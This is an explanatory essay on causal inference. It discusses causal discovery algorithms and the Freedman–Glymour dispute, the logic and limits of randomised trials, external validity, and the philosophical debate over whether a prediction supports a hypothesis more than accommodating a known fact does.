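Cartwright argued that a causal conclusion always needs a causal premise, a view she summed up in the slogan "no causes in, no causes out". Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved a related result, the causal hierarchy theorem, in 2022. For almost every possible causal system, including systems with hidden factors, another system would produce exactly the same observations but respond differently to some intervention. The exceptions have measure zero. Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, conclude that answering causal questions from such observations requires adding explicit causal hypotheses.

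The algorithms are consistent with both claims because the Markov and faithfulness conditions are causal premises. They connect causes with probabilities, although they aren't specific to cars or vitamins. The theorem also covers systems that violate these conditions. In the car example, carelessness could make both breakdowns and lateness more common, while flat batteries also affect punctuality directly, by exactly the amount that hides this. The theorem counts that system as a rival, but faithfulness excludes it.

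The phrase "almost every" may also make the theorem sound more damaging than it is. A missing arrow is as special as an exact cancellation, because it requires an influence of exactly zero. In a system drawn at random from all possible ones, every variable would influence every later one, and hidden factors would affect them all. The records would then contain no independences, and the program would link every pair of variables without any arrowheads. The program is useful only for systems in which many possible influences are absent or too weak to detect. Cartwright thought that nature was rarely so simple. Glymour answered that an inquiry that found the main causes of a social phenomenon and neglected the small ones would be a triumph.

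A collider pattern is also weaker evidence when common causes may be missing from the data. Freedman's *From Association to Causation via Regression* (1997) discusses two graphs that Pearl had drawn. In one, two independent variables both influence a third. In the other, the first variable and the third share a hidden cause, and the second and the third share a different one. Both graphs can produce the same data, but in the second graph, changing either of the first two variables would not affect the third. The pattern still shows, given the two conditions, that the third variable doesn't cause either of the other two. Spirtes and colleagues later wrote programs that allow for hidden common causes, and these yield fewer conclusions.

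### The dispute with Humphreys and Freedman

Freedman wrote that in this theory "causation is obtained not by mathematical proof but by mathematical assumption". The arrows that the programs find stand for whatever we assume the arrows in the underlying graph stand for, whether causes or mere associations. The programs' inventors could agree with this, since they stated their assumptions openly. They disagreed with Freedman about whether the assumptions were believable and whether the programs worked.

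Freedman and the philosopher Paul Humphreys reviewed the book in 1996, and Freedman's editors later reprinted the review as *The Grand Leap* (2009). The reviewers found the algorithms computationally impressive but wrote that the algorithms' advocates had no real success stories. Freedman then reran some of the book's examples with the inventors' software.

One example used a survey, previously analysed by Ronald Rindfuss and colleagues, on the age at which women have their first child. The program's output implied that race and religion cause the region where a woman grew up. The program's inventors had also reversed some signs in the data by mistake, so women who had smoked by the age of 16 seemed to have their first child about two years later than similar women who had not. With the correct signs, they had it almost a year earlier. Freedman wrote that anyone can make a mistake entering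 data, but that the inventors should have noticed such an implausible result.

Another example concerned the US Armed Forces Qualification Test, whose total score combines some of its subtests. From seven subtest scores for 6,224 people, the program correctly picked out the three that went into the total. Spirtes and colleagues said ordinary regression could not do this. Freedman ran the regression and found that, of the other four subtests, two had coefficients no larger than chance would produce and two had negative coefficients, which test designers avoid. That left the same three subtests. He also found that the program made the total score a cause of the subtests unless the user ruled this out. When he ruled it out, four of the subtests formed a causal loop, which the program's own assumptions forbid.

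Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines (1997) answered the critics in *Reply to Humphreys and Freedman's review of causation, prediction, and search*, as did Korb and Wallace (1997) in *In search of the philosopher's stone*. In 1999 Glymour returned to the test scores and wrote that regression had excluded only two subtests, while the program had excluded all four. He and Freedman were both right about the figures. Getting the full answer from regression required knowing how designers build tests, while a user of the program needed to know only that the total doesn't cause its parts. The example is also easy, as Freedman pointed out, because the total really is a weighted sum of subtests.

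The two sides also disagreed about simulations, in which a computer generates data from a graph that the researchers have chosen. Glymour reported that in a very large simulation study, the standard search programs of the 1980s found the correct model in 11 to 13% of cases. His group's early program produced a list of models that included the correct one in more than 90% of cases. Freedman agreed that the algorithms did very well on simulated data, but noted that such data are generated to satisfy the assumptions.

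Freedman and Humphreys (1999) were not persuaded by the replies. In *Are there algorithms that discover causal structure?*, they wrote that the theorems had no implications for samples of any realistic size. The theorems guarantee that the program will almost certainly reach the right answer as the sample grows without limit, but the size needed depends on the unknown system. If two influences nearly cancel and leave a correlation of 0.01, researchers need about 40,000 cases to distinguish it reliably from zero. For a correlation of 0.001, they need about four million. Glymour conceded that no single sample size is large enough for every system. *Detection of Unfaithfulness and Robust Causal Inference* linked this problem to weaker versions of faithfulness. The later *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects Under The k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption* offered a method with a guarantee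 that covers all the systems its assumption allows, but that assumption excludes some near-cancellations as well as exact ones.

Kungurtsev, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *"Cause" is Mechanistic Narrative within Scientific Domains*, looked for a paper on real data whose graph passed every test of the independences it implied, and could not find one. This standard is demanding, because even a correct graph that implied 100 independences would fail about five tests by chance at the usual 5% level. Still, when a graph fails some tests, researchers have to decide which failures to ignore.

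### Checks against experiments

The most direct way to settle the dispute is to compare the output of such programs with the results of interventions. Glymour described five cases in which an intervention or independent knowledge had borne out a prediction. The best concerns Spartina, a grass that grows in the Cape Fear estuary in North Carolina. A biologist had measured 14 environmental properties at 45 sites, and believed that both acidity and salinity directly affected how much grass grew. Various regressions gave conflicting answers. The program's output implied that only acidity had a direct effect. Glymour's group then obtained the biologist's thesis, which described a randomised greenhouse experiment that varied acidity, salinity and aeration for plugs of grass from the same estuary. Acidity affected growth, and the other two had no effect when acidity stayed the same.

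Another of his cases is much weaker. In 1993 Marek Druzdzel and Glymour predicted that universities could reduce their dropout rates by admitting students with higher test scores. Carnegie Mellon changed its scholarships to attract such students, and scores rose and the dropout rate fell. But there was no comparison group, and many other things could have changed at the university in those years. Glymour also chose all five cases himself, so they show that the programs can succeed but not how often they do.

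Tests in genetics are larger, because biologists can switch off one gene at a time and measure the rest. In 2010 Marloes Maathuis and colleagues used measurements of 5,361 genes in 63 cultures of ordinary yeast to predict the effects of deleting single genes. Their method found the graphs compatible with the data, then calculated the effect each graph implied. They compared the predictions with experiments on 234 strains, each lacking one gene, which gave about 1.25 million possible effects. They counted the largest tenth of these as the ones to find, and the method's strongest predictions included more of them than random guessing or two standard regression methods did. This is good evidence that the programs can extract causal information from observations. But the test assessed a ranking of effects, which a biologist could use to choose which genes to delete first without trusting any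 single arrow in the graphs.

In 2005, Karen Sachs and colleagues studied 11 signalling molecules in thousands of individual human immune cells. Their program recovered most of the connections that biologists already accepted. It also inferred that one protein, Erk, affects another, Akt, and the researchers confirmed this by suppressing Erk in a separate experiment. But their data included cells in which they had stimulated or blocked particular molecules, and these interventions helped determine the direction of the connections. The study therefore shows little about what a program can do with observations alone. Poinsot and colleagues note that known answers are scarce in this field, and that researchers who use the Sachs data as a test rely on expert opinion about the true graph.

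In 2022, Mathieu Chevalley and colleagues released a much larger test, CausalBench. It contains measurements of more than 200,000 individual cells from two human cell lines in which researchers had suppressed single genes. Many methods could not handle so many variables. Data from interventions should make finding causes easier, and methods that use such data do better on simulated data. On CausalBench, however, they did no better than methods that used only undisturbed cells, which supports Freedman's warning about relying on simulations.

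### Judging a graph by its predictions

Experiments that could check a whole causal graph are rare. Janzing, Faller and Vankadara (2023), in *Reinterpreting causal discovery as the task of predicting unobserved joint statistics*, therefore propose judging a graph by whether it correctly predicts relations between variables that nobody has yet measured together.

Suppose one survey of the vitamin population asks about the pill and the habit, another asks about the habit and health, and nobody has asked the same people about the pill and health. The two surveys alone don't determine how the pill and health are related. Of every thousand people, 400 take the pill and have the habit, and 350 have the habit and are healthy. The number of healthy takers could be anywhere from 250 to 350 among people with the habit, and from 0 to 100 among people without it. So the rate of good health among the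 500 takers could be anywhere from 50% to 90%.

The graph pill → habit → health narrows this range to a single figure. By the Markov condition, taking the pill is unrelated to health among people with the same habit, so the two surveys together imply a rate of 60% among pill takers. A third survey covering both the pill and health can test this figure without an experiment. Graphs with more variables can yield more such predictions. If twenty normally distributed variables form a single chain, the 19 correlations between neighbours predict the other 171.

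A graph's success on past surveys would mean little if some graph could have fitted whatever the surveys showed. Janzing and colleagues measure this flexibility by the largest number of yes-or-no questions for which every possible combination of answers is matched by some available graph. For twenty variables, that number is at most 276, while there are 3,420 possible questions of the form "is this pair independent, given that third variable?" A graph that correctly predicts the answers to a large share of them is therefore likely to do well on the rest.

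By this standard, an incomplete graph can be better than a more accurate one. If a confounder is too weak for the statistical tests to detect, a graph that omits it will predict the results better than one that includes it. Janzing and colleagues accept this because they want useful predictions and don't assume that a true graph exists.

Their proposal makes causal graphs easier to check, but it has a drawback for anyone who wants to act on them. The graphs pill → habit → health, pill ← habit → health and pill ← habit ← health all predict 60% for the third survey, so its result can't distinguish between them. Only the first implies that giving people pills would improve their health. Janzing and colleagues sketch ways of treating some interventions as further variables to predict, but data on such interventions can only be collected if someone or something changes who takes the pill.

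## Why does a controlled experiment support a causal claim, and what does it leave open?

To find out which of the vitamin graphs is right, someone has to change who takes the pill. The philosopher John Stuart Mill described the reasoning behind such tests in 1843 and called it the method of difference. If an effect occurs in one case but not in another, and the cases are alike except that some factor is present only in the first, then that factor is the cause or a necessary part of it. In Mill's example, someone plunges a bird into carbon dioxide and it suffocates. The bird was well a moment earlier and nothing else important had changed, so the gas killed it. Mill thought that no other method could give certainty about causes from direct experience, and he gave much less weight to successful predictions.

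The two cases must differ in only one respect, apart from differences we already know don't matter. Mill thought nature rarely supplies such a pair, because many things vary at once, whereas an experimenter can start from a familiar situation and introduce a single definite change. Even then, the effect might come from how the experimenter made the change. For example, rough handling could have killed the bird. An experimenter can check this by plunging another bird into a jar of ordinary air.

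Laboratory scientists try to meet Mill's demand by holding other causes fixed, or by measuring their effects and subtracting them. Angus Deaton and Nancy Cartwright point out in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials* (2018) that this works when the experimenter already knows a good deal about the other causes. A chemist usually has that knowledge, but a doctor comparing two patients of the same age, sex and diagnosis does not, because the patients still differ in their genes, diets and histories, and nobody has a complete list of what matters.

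### What random assignment proves

Random assignment gives up on making the cases alike. Suppose that n people join a trial and the investigator draws lots to choose m of them for treatment. Let X_i be 1 if person i gets the treatment and 0 otherwise. Each person's potential outcomes, Y_i(1) and Y_i(0), are fixed before the draw, and each person has the same chance, m/n, of treatment. The average outcome in the treated group is (1/m) Σ X_i Y_i(1), where Σ adds up over all n people. Averaged over all the ways the draw could turn out, this is

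E[(1/m) Σ X_i Y_i(1)] = (1/m) Σ (m/n) Y_i(1) = (1/n) Σ Y_i(1).

The right-hand side is what the average outcome would be if everyone in the trial received the treatment. By the same steps, the untreated group's expected average is (1/n) Σ Y_i(0). The expected difference between the groups is therefore (1/n) Σ [Y_i(1) − Y_i(0)], the average treatment effect among the people in the trial. Statisticians call an estimate unbiased if its expected value equals the quantity being estimated.

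The proof does not refer to confounders, and it allows the treatment to affect each person differently. Its main premise is that drawing lots gave everyone the same chance of being treated. In an observational study, unconfoundedness is a claim about why some people took the treatment and others didn't, which the investigator may not know. In this experiment the investigator does know, because the lots decided who was treated.

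"Right on average" is a weaker guarantee than it may sound. Suppose four patients rate their health out of ten. Ann would score 1 without a treatment and 3 with it, Ben 3 either way, Carla 5 without it and 9 with it, and Dan 7 without it and 9 with it. The average treatment effect is 2. If the investigator picks two of them at random to treat, the trial can turn out in six ways.

| Treated | Average score, treated | Average score, untreated | Estimated effect |
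|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Ben | 3 | 6 | −3 |
| Ann and Carla | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Ann and Dan | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Ben and Carla | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Ben and Dan | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Carla and Dan | 9 | 2 | 7 |

The six estimates average exactly 2, but the investigator sees only one row. If it is the top row, a treatment that harms nobody appears to do serious damage.

### Eight cups of tea

An investigator who sees one row needs to know how easily chance could have produced it. In a chapter first published in 1935, the statistician Ronald Fisher explained how random assignment lets the investigator calculate this (Fisher (1956), reprinted in *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea*). A lady says she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into a cup first. Fisher proposed giving her eight cups in random order, four of each kind, and asking her to pick out the four with the milk first. She can pick four cups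 in 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 = 1,680 ways if order counts, and each set of four can be picked in 24 orders, so there are 1,680 / 24 = 70 possible sets. If she can't taste the difference, she has one chance in 70 of getting every cup right.

That figure would be wrong if the cups also differed in some other way that matched the order of pouring. If all the milk-first cups also contained sugar, she could separate the two kinds without knowing which was which, and by guessing she would label every cup correctly half the time. Fisher thought it useless to demand that the cups be identical in everything but the order of pouring. Some cups will be thicker than others, the tea will get stronger while someone pours it, the later cups will be cooler, and there will be other differences that nobody could list in full.

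Instead, Fisher let these differences stand and used a physical device, such as dice or cards, to decide which cups got the milk first. Suppose the lady can't taste the order of pouring but is certain to pick the four thinnest cups. Each of the 70 possible sets of four cups is equally likely to be drawn, so the chance that the drawn set matches hers is one in 70. If she instead picks each set S with some probability p_S, the chance of a match is Σ p_S × 1/70, which is still one in 70 because the probabilities p_S add up to 1. The other differences between the cups therefore can't change the chance of a match, however large they are.

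The tea test used a random draw, but in the study of asbestos in drinking water, nobody had randomly chosen which census tracts got the fibres. The study's P-value therefore depended on the analysts' assumption that the remaining differences between tracts behaved like a random draw.

If the lady gets one cup of each kind wrong, her result is unconvincing, because she would have a 24% chance of doing at least that well by guessing. Of the 70 possible answers, 16 contain those two mistakes and one is perfect. With twelve cups, the same two mistakes would be more convincing, because only 37 of the 924 possible answers (4%) would be as good or better. Fisher also refused to rest a conclusion on one striking result, since rare coincidences happen. He thought researchers had demonstrated a phenomenon when they knew how to run an experiment that would rarely fail to show it.

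### Are causal claims about experiments?

Some writers use experiments to define what can count as a cause. Paul Holland summed up his view as "no causation without manipulation". He accepted "she did well in the exam because her teacher coached her" as a causal claim, since the same student might have gone without coaching. He rejected "she did well in the exam because she is a woman" because being a woman is an attribute of the student, not a treatment she might or might not have received.

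Holland's requirement that causes be manipulable is very restrictive. Nobody can move the Moon, but its gravity causes the tides. Employers can also reject applicants because of their race, and Marcellesi (2016) argues in *Causation and Experimentation from Philosophy to Evidence-Based Policy* that race can be a cause. Researchers can send employers job applications that are identical except for names suggesting different races. Holland could reply that such a study changes what employers believe about an applicant's race, not the race itself, and that changing the belief is enough to support a claim about discrimination.

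The philosopher James Woodward avoids the difficulty with the Moon. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), he argues that, roughly, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. The intervention has to be a physical event, unlike Pearl's do(X = 1), which is an operation on a model. But humans don't have to be able to carry out the intervention. If something shifted the Moon without affecting the oceans in any other way, the tides would change, so the Moon causes tides.

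Woodward's account is about what causal claims mean, and it doesn't require anyone to do an experiment before making one. To call a vase fragile is to say that it would break if someone dropped it, and a person who knows about porcelain can be sure of this without dropping the vase. Likewise, the claim that smoking causes cancer is about what would happen if people's smoking changed, and evidence for it could come from any source that bears on that question. A randomised experiment has the advantage of being close to what the claim describes, because the coin toss acts as an intervention.

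Critics of Woodward's account point out that he defines an intervention in causal terms, as a change that affects Y only through X, so the definition can't teach anyone what causation is from scratch. Woodward accepts this but thinks the account is still informative, since someone can know how a coin toss works without knowing whether the pill is effective. Marcellesi reports a different complaint, that the account adds little to older theories of causation based on probabilities or on what would have happened otherwise. Marcellesi also thinks that people exaggerate the connection between causation and experiments. The proof about random assignment holds even if all these critics are right, because it uses only potential outcomes and the random draw.

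### Does randomisation balance the groups?

Randomisation can leave the groups in a trial different in some respects. The philosopher John Worrall argued this in 2002 against the claim, sometimes made by enthusiasts for randomised trials, that it makes the groups alike in every respect, known and unknown. Any one factor will probably be fairly evenly spread, but there are "indefinitely many possible confounding factors", so the chance that at least one is badly unbalanced may be high. He is right about that. If a hundred independent factors each have a 5% chance of a marked imbalance, the chance of at least one such imbalance is 1 − 0.95^100, or more than 99%.

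The statistician Stephen Senn answered that only one variable matters here, the outcome, however many factors affect it (Senn (2012), in *Randomization, ratios and rationality*). Other factors matter only in so far as they affect the outcome, and together they can't account for more variation than it has. Suppose that blood pressure among patients has a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10 points, and that a trial puts 200 patients in each group. If a single factor accounts for all this variation, chance will typically make the groups differ by 10 × √(2/200) = 1 point. If a hundred independent factors share the variation equally, each has a standard deviation of 1 point and typically contributes a difference of 0.1. Some of these differences favour one group and some the other, so together they also typically come to √100 × 0.1 = 1 point.

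The investigator can also estimate that figure without a list of factors, because it depends only on how much blood pressure varies within each group. Fisher's probability calculation therefore already allows for imbalances of this kind. Maziarz (2025), in *Does randomization assert the balance across trial arms*, likewise concludes that Worrall's argument from indefinitely many confounders conflicts with statistical theory. Senn (2013) agreed with much of Worrall's argument, including that trials can't supply all the evidence medicine needs, but thought Worrall had gone too far.

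Although Worrall (2007, in *Evidence in Medicine and Evidence-Based Medicine*) questioned the special weight that doctors give to trials, he accepted another reason for randomising. When Austin Bradford Hill tested streptomycin in the 1940s, random assignment stopped doctors from giving the drug to the patients they thought needed it most, or from overcompensating to avoid doing so. Deaton and Cartwright reply that any rule that leaves no room for discretion would do the same. Treating every second patient is such a rule, but a doctor who knows that the next patient will get no drug can delay admitting someone. If the random draw is concealed, the doctor cannot know the assignment in advance.

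That is a practical reason to randomise, and the tea test gives a reason of principle. Worrall is right about balance, but his conclusion that there is no good reason to randomise therefore doesn't follow from that. Larroulet Philippi (2022), in *There is Cause to Randomize*, reaches a similar conclusion about the philosophical arguments against randomising, but defends the preference for randomised studies only in some cases.

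### How far off can a single trial be?

Deaton and Cartwright accept the proof that a randomised trial is unbiased but think its practical value is limited. They quote a manual from the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, which said that evaluators can be confident of having found a programme's true impact because they have eliminated every other factor. This is false because it requires the other causes to balance exactly in the evaluators' trial, and a random draw can leave them badly out of balance, as with Ann and Ben.

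The usual protection is to calculate the standard error, but this can fail when a few people respond very differently from the rest. Deaton and Cartwright simulated a treatment that helped a few people enormously and made most slightly worse off, with an average effect of zero. Trials with 25 people in each group found a statistically significant effect 14% of the time instead of the expected 5%. Most of these false positives came from trials in which one of the few people who would benefit enormously was in the untreated group, which made the treatment seem harmful. With 500 in each group, the rate fell to 6%. Deaton and Cartwright suggest that small loans to poor entrepreneurs might also help a few people enormously and leave most slightly worse off.

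Alwyn Young re-analysed 53 papers on experiments in economics journals. He repeated the significance tests by Fisher's method, comparing each result with what other random assignments of the same people would have produced. For 30 to 40% of the individual effects reported as significant, he could not rule out that the treatment had no effect on anyone. The original trials may have been properly randomised, but the statistical analysis was wrong.

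Larger trials reduce such errors, and so does using what investigators already know. Suppose a doctor expects Ann and Ben to do badly and Carla and Dan to do well. The doctor can put each pair in a block and toss a coin in each block to decide who gets the treatment. This rules out the two most misleading rows of the table. The remaining estimates are 1, 2, 2 and 3, which still average 2. Fisher recommended randomizing within blocks. William Gosset, a statistician at the Guinness brewery, argued that carefully chosen layouts without any randomness gave more precise results in farming trials. Deaton and Cartwright think he was right about precision. But without random assignment, he had no equivalent of the one chance in 70. Randomizing within blocks gets much of the precision and still allows that kind of calculation.

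Prior knowledge can make a trial hard to justify. In the 1970s, doctors developed a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, for newborns whose lungs were failing. In early use, the death rate fell from 80% to 20%. The inventors then ran a trial in which each success with the machine raised the chance that the next baby would get it. One baby got conventional treatment and died, and eleven got the machine and lived. In a later trial, four of ten babies on conventional treatment died, and none of the nine on the machine did.

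Deaton and Cartwright, who take the case from Worrall, see these deaths as a result of ignoring what doctors already knew. The last trial was not overwhelming evidence by itself. If the same four babies would have died under either treatment, randomly assigning ten babies to conventional treatment and nine to the machine would put all four in the conventional group about one time in 18. Most of the case for the machine came from the earlier results and from the doctors' understanding of the disease. A sceptic could answer that the earlier results compared babies treated at different times, when their care might have differed in other ways. Deaton and Cartwright grant that randomisation helps to persuade an audience that doesn't share the investigator's beliefs, but think science can't build up knowledge if researchers routinely refuse to use what they already know.

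### What can go wrong after the draw?

The proof compares everyone who was assigned the treatment with everyone who wasn't, but in practice some people drop out. Suppose that the vitamin pill is useless and that 225 of the 500 people in each group are healthy at the end. If the pill causes nausea that leads 100 unhealthy people to drop out of the treated group, the investigator finds 225 healthy people among the remaining 400. The useless pill then appears to help, because 56% of the remaining treated group is healthy, against 45% of the other group.

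Investigators can fix this by continuing to record the outcomes of people who stop the treatment and counting them in their assigned group. If they can't trace the 100 who left, any number of those people might be healthy, so the treated group's rate lies between 45% and 65%. The apparent benefit could then be anything from zero to 20 percentage points. Narrowing that range requires an assumption about the missing people.

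Comparing people by the group they drew measures the effect of offering a treatment, which is smaller than the effect of taking it if some people refuse. Suppose 80% of those who draw the pill take it, nobody else does, and the group offered it ends up 12 points healthier. Dividing 12 by 0.8 gives an effect of 15 points among those who took it. This calculation uses the draw as an instrument, like the draft lottery, and likewise assumes that the draw affected health only through the pill.

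Participants who know which group they are in can violate that assumption, because people who know they have the real drug may feel better or look after themselves differently. Researchers therefore give the other group a dummy pill and don't tell patients or doctors who is getting which, a practice called blinding. Blinding doesn't always last. In a large American trial of hormone therapy, nearly half the women on hormones learned which treatment they had, compared with only a small percentage of those on the dummy pill. Researchers can check blinding by asking participants to guess their group. Some treatments, such as a job-training scheme or a cash payment, have no dummy version. Deaton and Cartwright add that a lack of blinding does not always cause bias, so someone has to judge each case.

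A trial can also mislead when one person's treatment affects another's outcome. Suppose 200 people are looking for work in a town with 100 vacancies. An investigator trains half of them, chosen at random, and the trained people fill 70 of the jobs while the untrained people fill 30. The estimated effect is 40 percentage points. But if the government trained everyone, 100 of the 200 would find work, the same number as if it had trained nobody. The proof fails because, like the adjustment formula, it assumes that nobody's outcome depends on who else gets the treatment. Researchers can deal with this by randomising whole towns, as long as people in one town don't compete for jobs in another.

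Finally, investigators can make a sound comparison but misidentify what caused the difference. In *The necessity of construct and external validity for deductive causal inference*, Esterling, Brady and Schwitzgebel (2025) imagine a laboratory that tests postcards sent to people called for jury service by a Californian court. A random half get a plain reminder, and the rest get a warning about fines and prison. Turnout is 10% higher with the warning, and the laboratory concludes that "enforcement messages cause juror turnout". But the warning card also had more words, and the extra length might have caught people's attention. Random assignment justifies the claim that some difference between the cards raised turnout, but it doesn't show which difference was responsible.

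Mill had the same worry about the means of making a change, and further experiments can address it. The laboratory could print long and short versions of both messages and randomise recipients among the four. Deciding which other features to vary, such as the court's letterhead, would still require some theory of why people respond to letters from a court.

### Does the result hold elsewhere?

The invented laboratory repeats its experiment in a richer county next door and finds no effect. External validity is how far a result holds outside the setting where researchers obtained it, and the proof about random assignment doesn't address it. The average in the proof covers only the people in the trial, who are often volunteers or whoever was easiest to recruit.

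Cartwright (2016), in *Loose Talk Kills*, complains that policy writers conflate three claims: that a programme worked somewhere, that it works widely, and that it will work here. A trial supports the first. She argues that to predict the result in a new place from a trial, we need to assume that the same causal law operates in both places and that the factors that help or hinder the treatment are distributed in the same way.

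A cause often needs other conditions to produce its effect, which Deaton and Cartwright call support factors. A television left on can burn down a house, but only if there is also something like faulty wiring. Paying parents to send their children to school can raise attendance only if there is a school within reach. Suppose such payments raise attendance by 20 percentage points among children who live near a school and do nothing for the rest. The average effect is 16 points in a region where 80% of children live near a school and 2 points where only 10% do. Perfect trials in the two regions would give these different answers, and both would be correct. Deaton and Cartwright cite 29 real estimates of the effect of such payments, which ranged from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 38, though all but four had the expected sign.

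Repeating a trial doesn't necessarily show that its result will continue to hold. Bertrand Russell imagined a chicken that learns from long experience that the farmer's arrival means food, until the morning he wrings its neck. As Deaton and Cartwright note, a randomised trial on the days before would have given the chicken the same wrong expectation. The chicken didn't understand why the farmer was feeding it.

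Investigators who know the support factors and can measure them can recalculate the effect for a new place. A ministry that knows the effect for children who live near a school and for those who don't can weight the two effects by the share of each group in its own region, much as the adjustment formula reweights groups in an observational study. Marcellesi argues that theorists have worked out when such predictions are justified. Applying the theory is harder, because investigators still have to know what the support factors are, and these may differ in a new place. The laboratory that blames the richer county's wealth for its failed postcard is only guessing until it tests that explanation.

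A trial can be useful even if its results don't apply elsewhere. If a drug cures some patients in one hospital, doctors have learned that it can work, and any theory implying that it never could is wrong. A trial on a random sample of a country's people also estimates the average effect in that country directly.

### Are an experiment's assumptions easier to check?

Every causal conclusion from an experiment depends on assumptions about drop-out, blinding, interference and what the treatment really was, and applying the result elsewhere requires further assumptions. Freedman's advice to examine background hypotheses carefully applies to trials as much as to regressions. Trials and observational studies differ most in how they justify the comparison between the groups. In the vitamin records, the comparison rests on unconfoundedness, which data can't confirm. In a trial, the corresponding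 premise concerns what the investigator did, and other people can inspect the record of the random draw. Adam Morton makes a related point in *Acting to Know*, a draft book on the theory of experiments. He argues that someone who runs an experiment knows how the evidence came about, while someone who only observes may misjudge its worth.

Randomisation also guarantees overlap, because everyone could have been assigned to either group. Drop-outs are easy to count, and randomising whole towns can deal with interference between people in the same town. These advantages explain much of the reputation that experiments have. But investigators can't tell from the number of drop-outs how those people fared. Assuming that they did about as well as similar people who stayed is the same kind of assumption as unconfoundedness, and the result depends on it more as more people leave.

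Observational studies sometimes do better on the other assumptions. Studies that use hospital or tax records are often blinded without any effort by the researchers, because nobody in the records knew that a study would take place. The records may also cover everyone a policy would affect, while a trial covers only the few hundred people who agreed to join. A ministry that wants to know what vitamins would do for the whole country might therefore have to choose between a trial that makes a sound comparison among unrepresentative people and an observational study that makes a less secure comparison in the population it cares about.

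## Does predicting a fact support a hypothesis more than explaining it afterwards?

Researchers cannot randomly assign trade laws to nations or carbon dioxide levels to planets, but they can still work out what a hypothesis implies and check whether the facts agree. Philosophers call it accommodation when researchers already knew those facts and used them to construct the hypothesis, and they call a consequence that was not used in this way a novel prediction. They have argued since the nineteenth century about whether novel predictions support a hypothesis more than accommodated facts do, mostly with scientific hypotheses in general in mind, not just causal ones.

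### Whewell, Mill and Keynes

The British scientist and philosopher William Whewell thought that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result can't have done so by chance, and so must be true. People can adjust a hypothesis to fit facts they already know, but not a fact that nobody has observed. Mill disagreed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) quotes his remark that successful predictions are "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar". Discussing the wave theory of light, Mill argued that if light behaves like vibrations in an elastic fluid in enough ways to account for nearly everything known about it, it is no surprise that it does so in one more way. This reply is fair if the theory accounted for the known facts naturally, but poor if its defenders had added a new assumption for each fact.

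Yet Mill relied on checking predictions for questions where experiments are impossible, such as whether laws restricting trade make a nation richer. The method of difference would need two nations alike in everything except their trade laws, and no such pair exists. Mill recommended what he called the deductive method. The investigator first establishes how each cause works separately, for instance how people respond to prices, then calculates their combined effect and compares the result with what happens. Mill thought that without this comparison the calculation was little better than conjecture. This is consistent with his reply to Whewell, because the facts used in the comparison can be old ones. Much of the support also comes from the first step, in which the investigator learns about the causes independently.

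The economist John Maynard Keynes used a similar idea in 1921 to explain why prediction seems special. He called its peculiar virtue "altogether imaginary". People who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it, and that reason adds to the support from the data. If the hypothesis is only a guess, proposing it first adds no support.

The philosopher Karl Popper partly agreed with Whewell. He admired Einstein's general theory of relativity because it predicted that starlight passing close to the sun would bend by 1.75 arcseconds (about a two-thousandth of a degree), which measurements during the 1919 eclipse could have contradicted. He complained that psychoanalysts could explain any behaviour after the event. Popper thought only risky predictions tested a theory, but he denied that passing the test made the theory probable. Imre Lakatos applied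 this standard to whole research programmes, in which scientists keep revising a theory to deal with awkward facts. He thought a programme progressed if the revisions led to the discovery of new facts, and degenerated if they only patched up old failures.

### Does the fact have to be unknown?

Popper and Lakatos required a prediction to concern something not yet known. Astronomers knew by 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory implied, and Einstein's theory gave the right figure in 1915. On Popper's standard this success is not a prediction. Oddly, it would have been one if astronomers had measured the shift only afterwards.

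In 1973 Elie Zahar proposed that a fact can be novel for a theory if it played no part in the theory's construction, even if everyone already knew it. Philosophers call this use-novelty. Zahar thought Mercury's orbit qualified, since Einstein had not built his theory to fit it. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, list the Mercury case among several that historians still dispute, because it is hard to establish what a scientist had in mind.

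Another objection, in principle, is that if two scientists write down the same theory, and only one of them used Mercury's orbit to get there, the orbit can hardly be better evidence for one copy than for the other. Worrall answers that it matters whether a theorist *needed* the fact, not whether the theorist used it. For example, planets sometimes appear to move backwards against the stars. This follows at once if the Earth is itself a planet that periodically passes the others. Astronomers who followed Ptolemy kept the Earth still, so they had to give each planet an extra circle and choose its size to match the observations. Copernicus knew about the backward motion, as astronomers had for many centuries, but Worrall counts it as strong support for his theory and weak support for Ptolemy's. *Prediction and accommodation revisited* denies that the order in which theory and evidence appear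 matters at all.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term "weak predictivism" for the view that prediction is at most a sign of something else that makes a hypothesis credible. Strong predictivism is the view that predicting a fact is better in itself than explaining it afterwards. Weak predictivists disagree about what prediction is a sign of.

### Ninety-nine coin tosses

Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, suggested that successful prediction is a sign of a reliable method. Suppose someone watches 99 tosses of an ordinary coin, then reports the results and predicts heads on the 100th toss. Someone else writes down a sequence of 100 results in advance, ending in heads, and the first 99 turn out to be right. Both people now assert the same sequence, with the same 99 tosses as evidence. But the people Maher asked put the probability of heads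 on the last toss at about a half in the first case and close to one in the second.

Probability theory agrees with them. Let R be the hypothesis that a person has a reliable way of foreseeing tosses, and suppose P(R) is only one in a billion billion. A person without such a method would call 99 tosses correctly with probability (1/2)^99, which is about one in 634 billion billion billion. After the 99 successes, the odds in favour of R are roughly

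P(R) / (1/2)^99 ≈ 634 billion to one.

Anyone can read back 99 results, with or without a method, so the first person's success does not change P(R). Maher showed that the advantage of prediction disappears when we already know how reliable the method is. Some evidence suggests that people reason this way. In *Do people prefer prediction over accommodation*, an experiment with a medical scenario, participants tended to regard a doctor who had predicted the evidence as more reliable than one who had accommodated it, though the researchers called this finding tentative.

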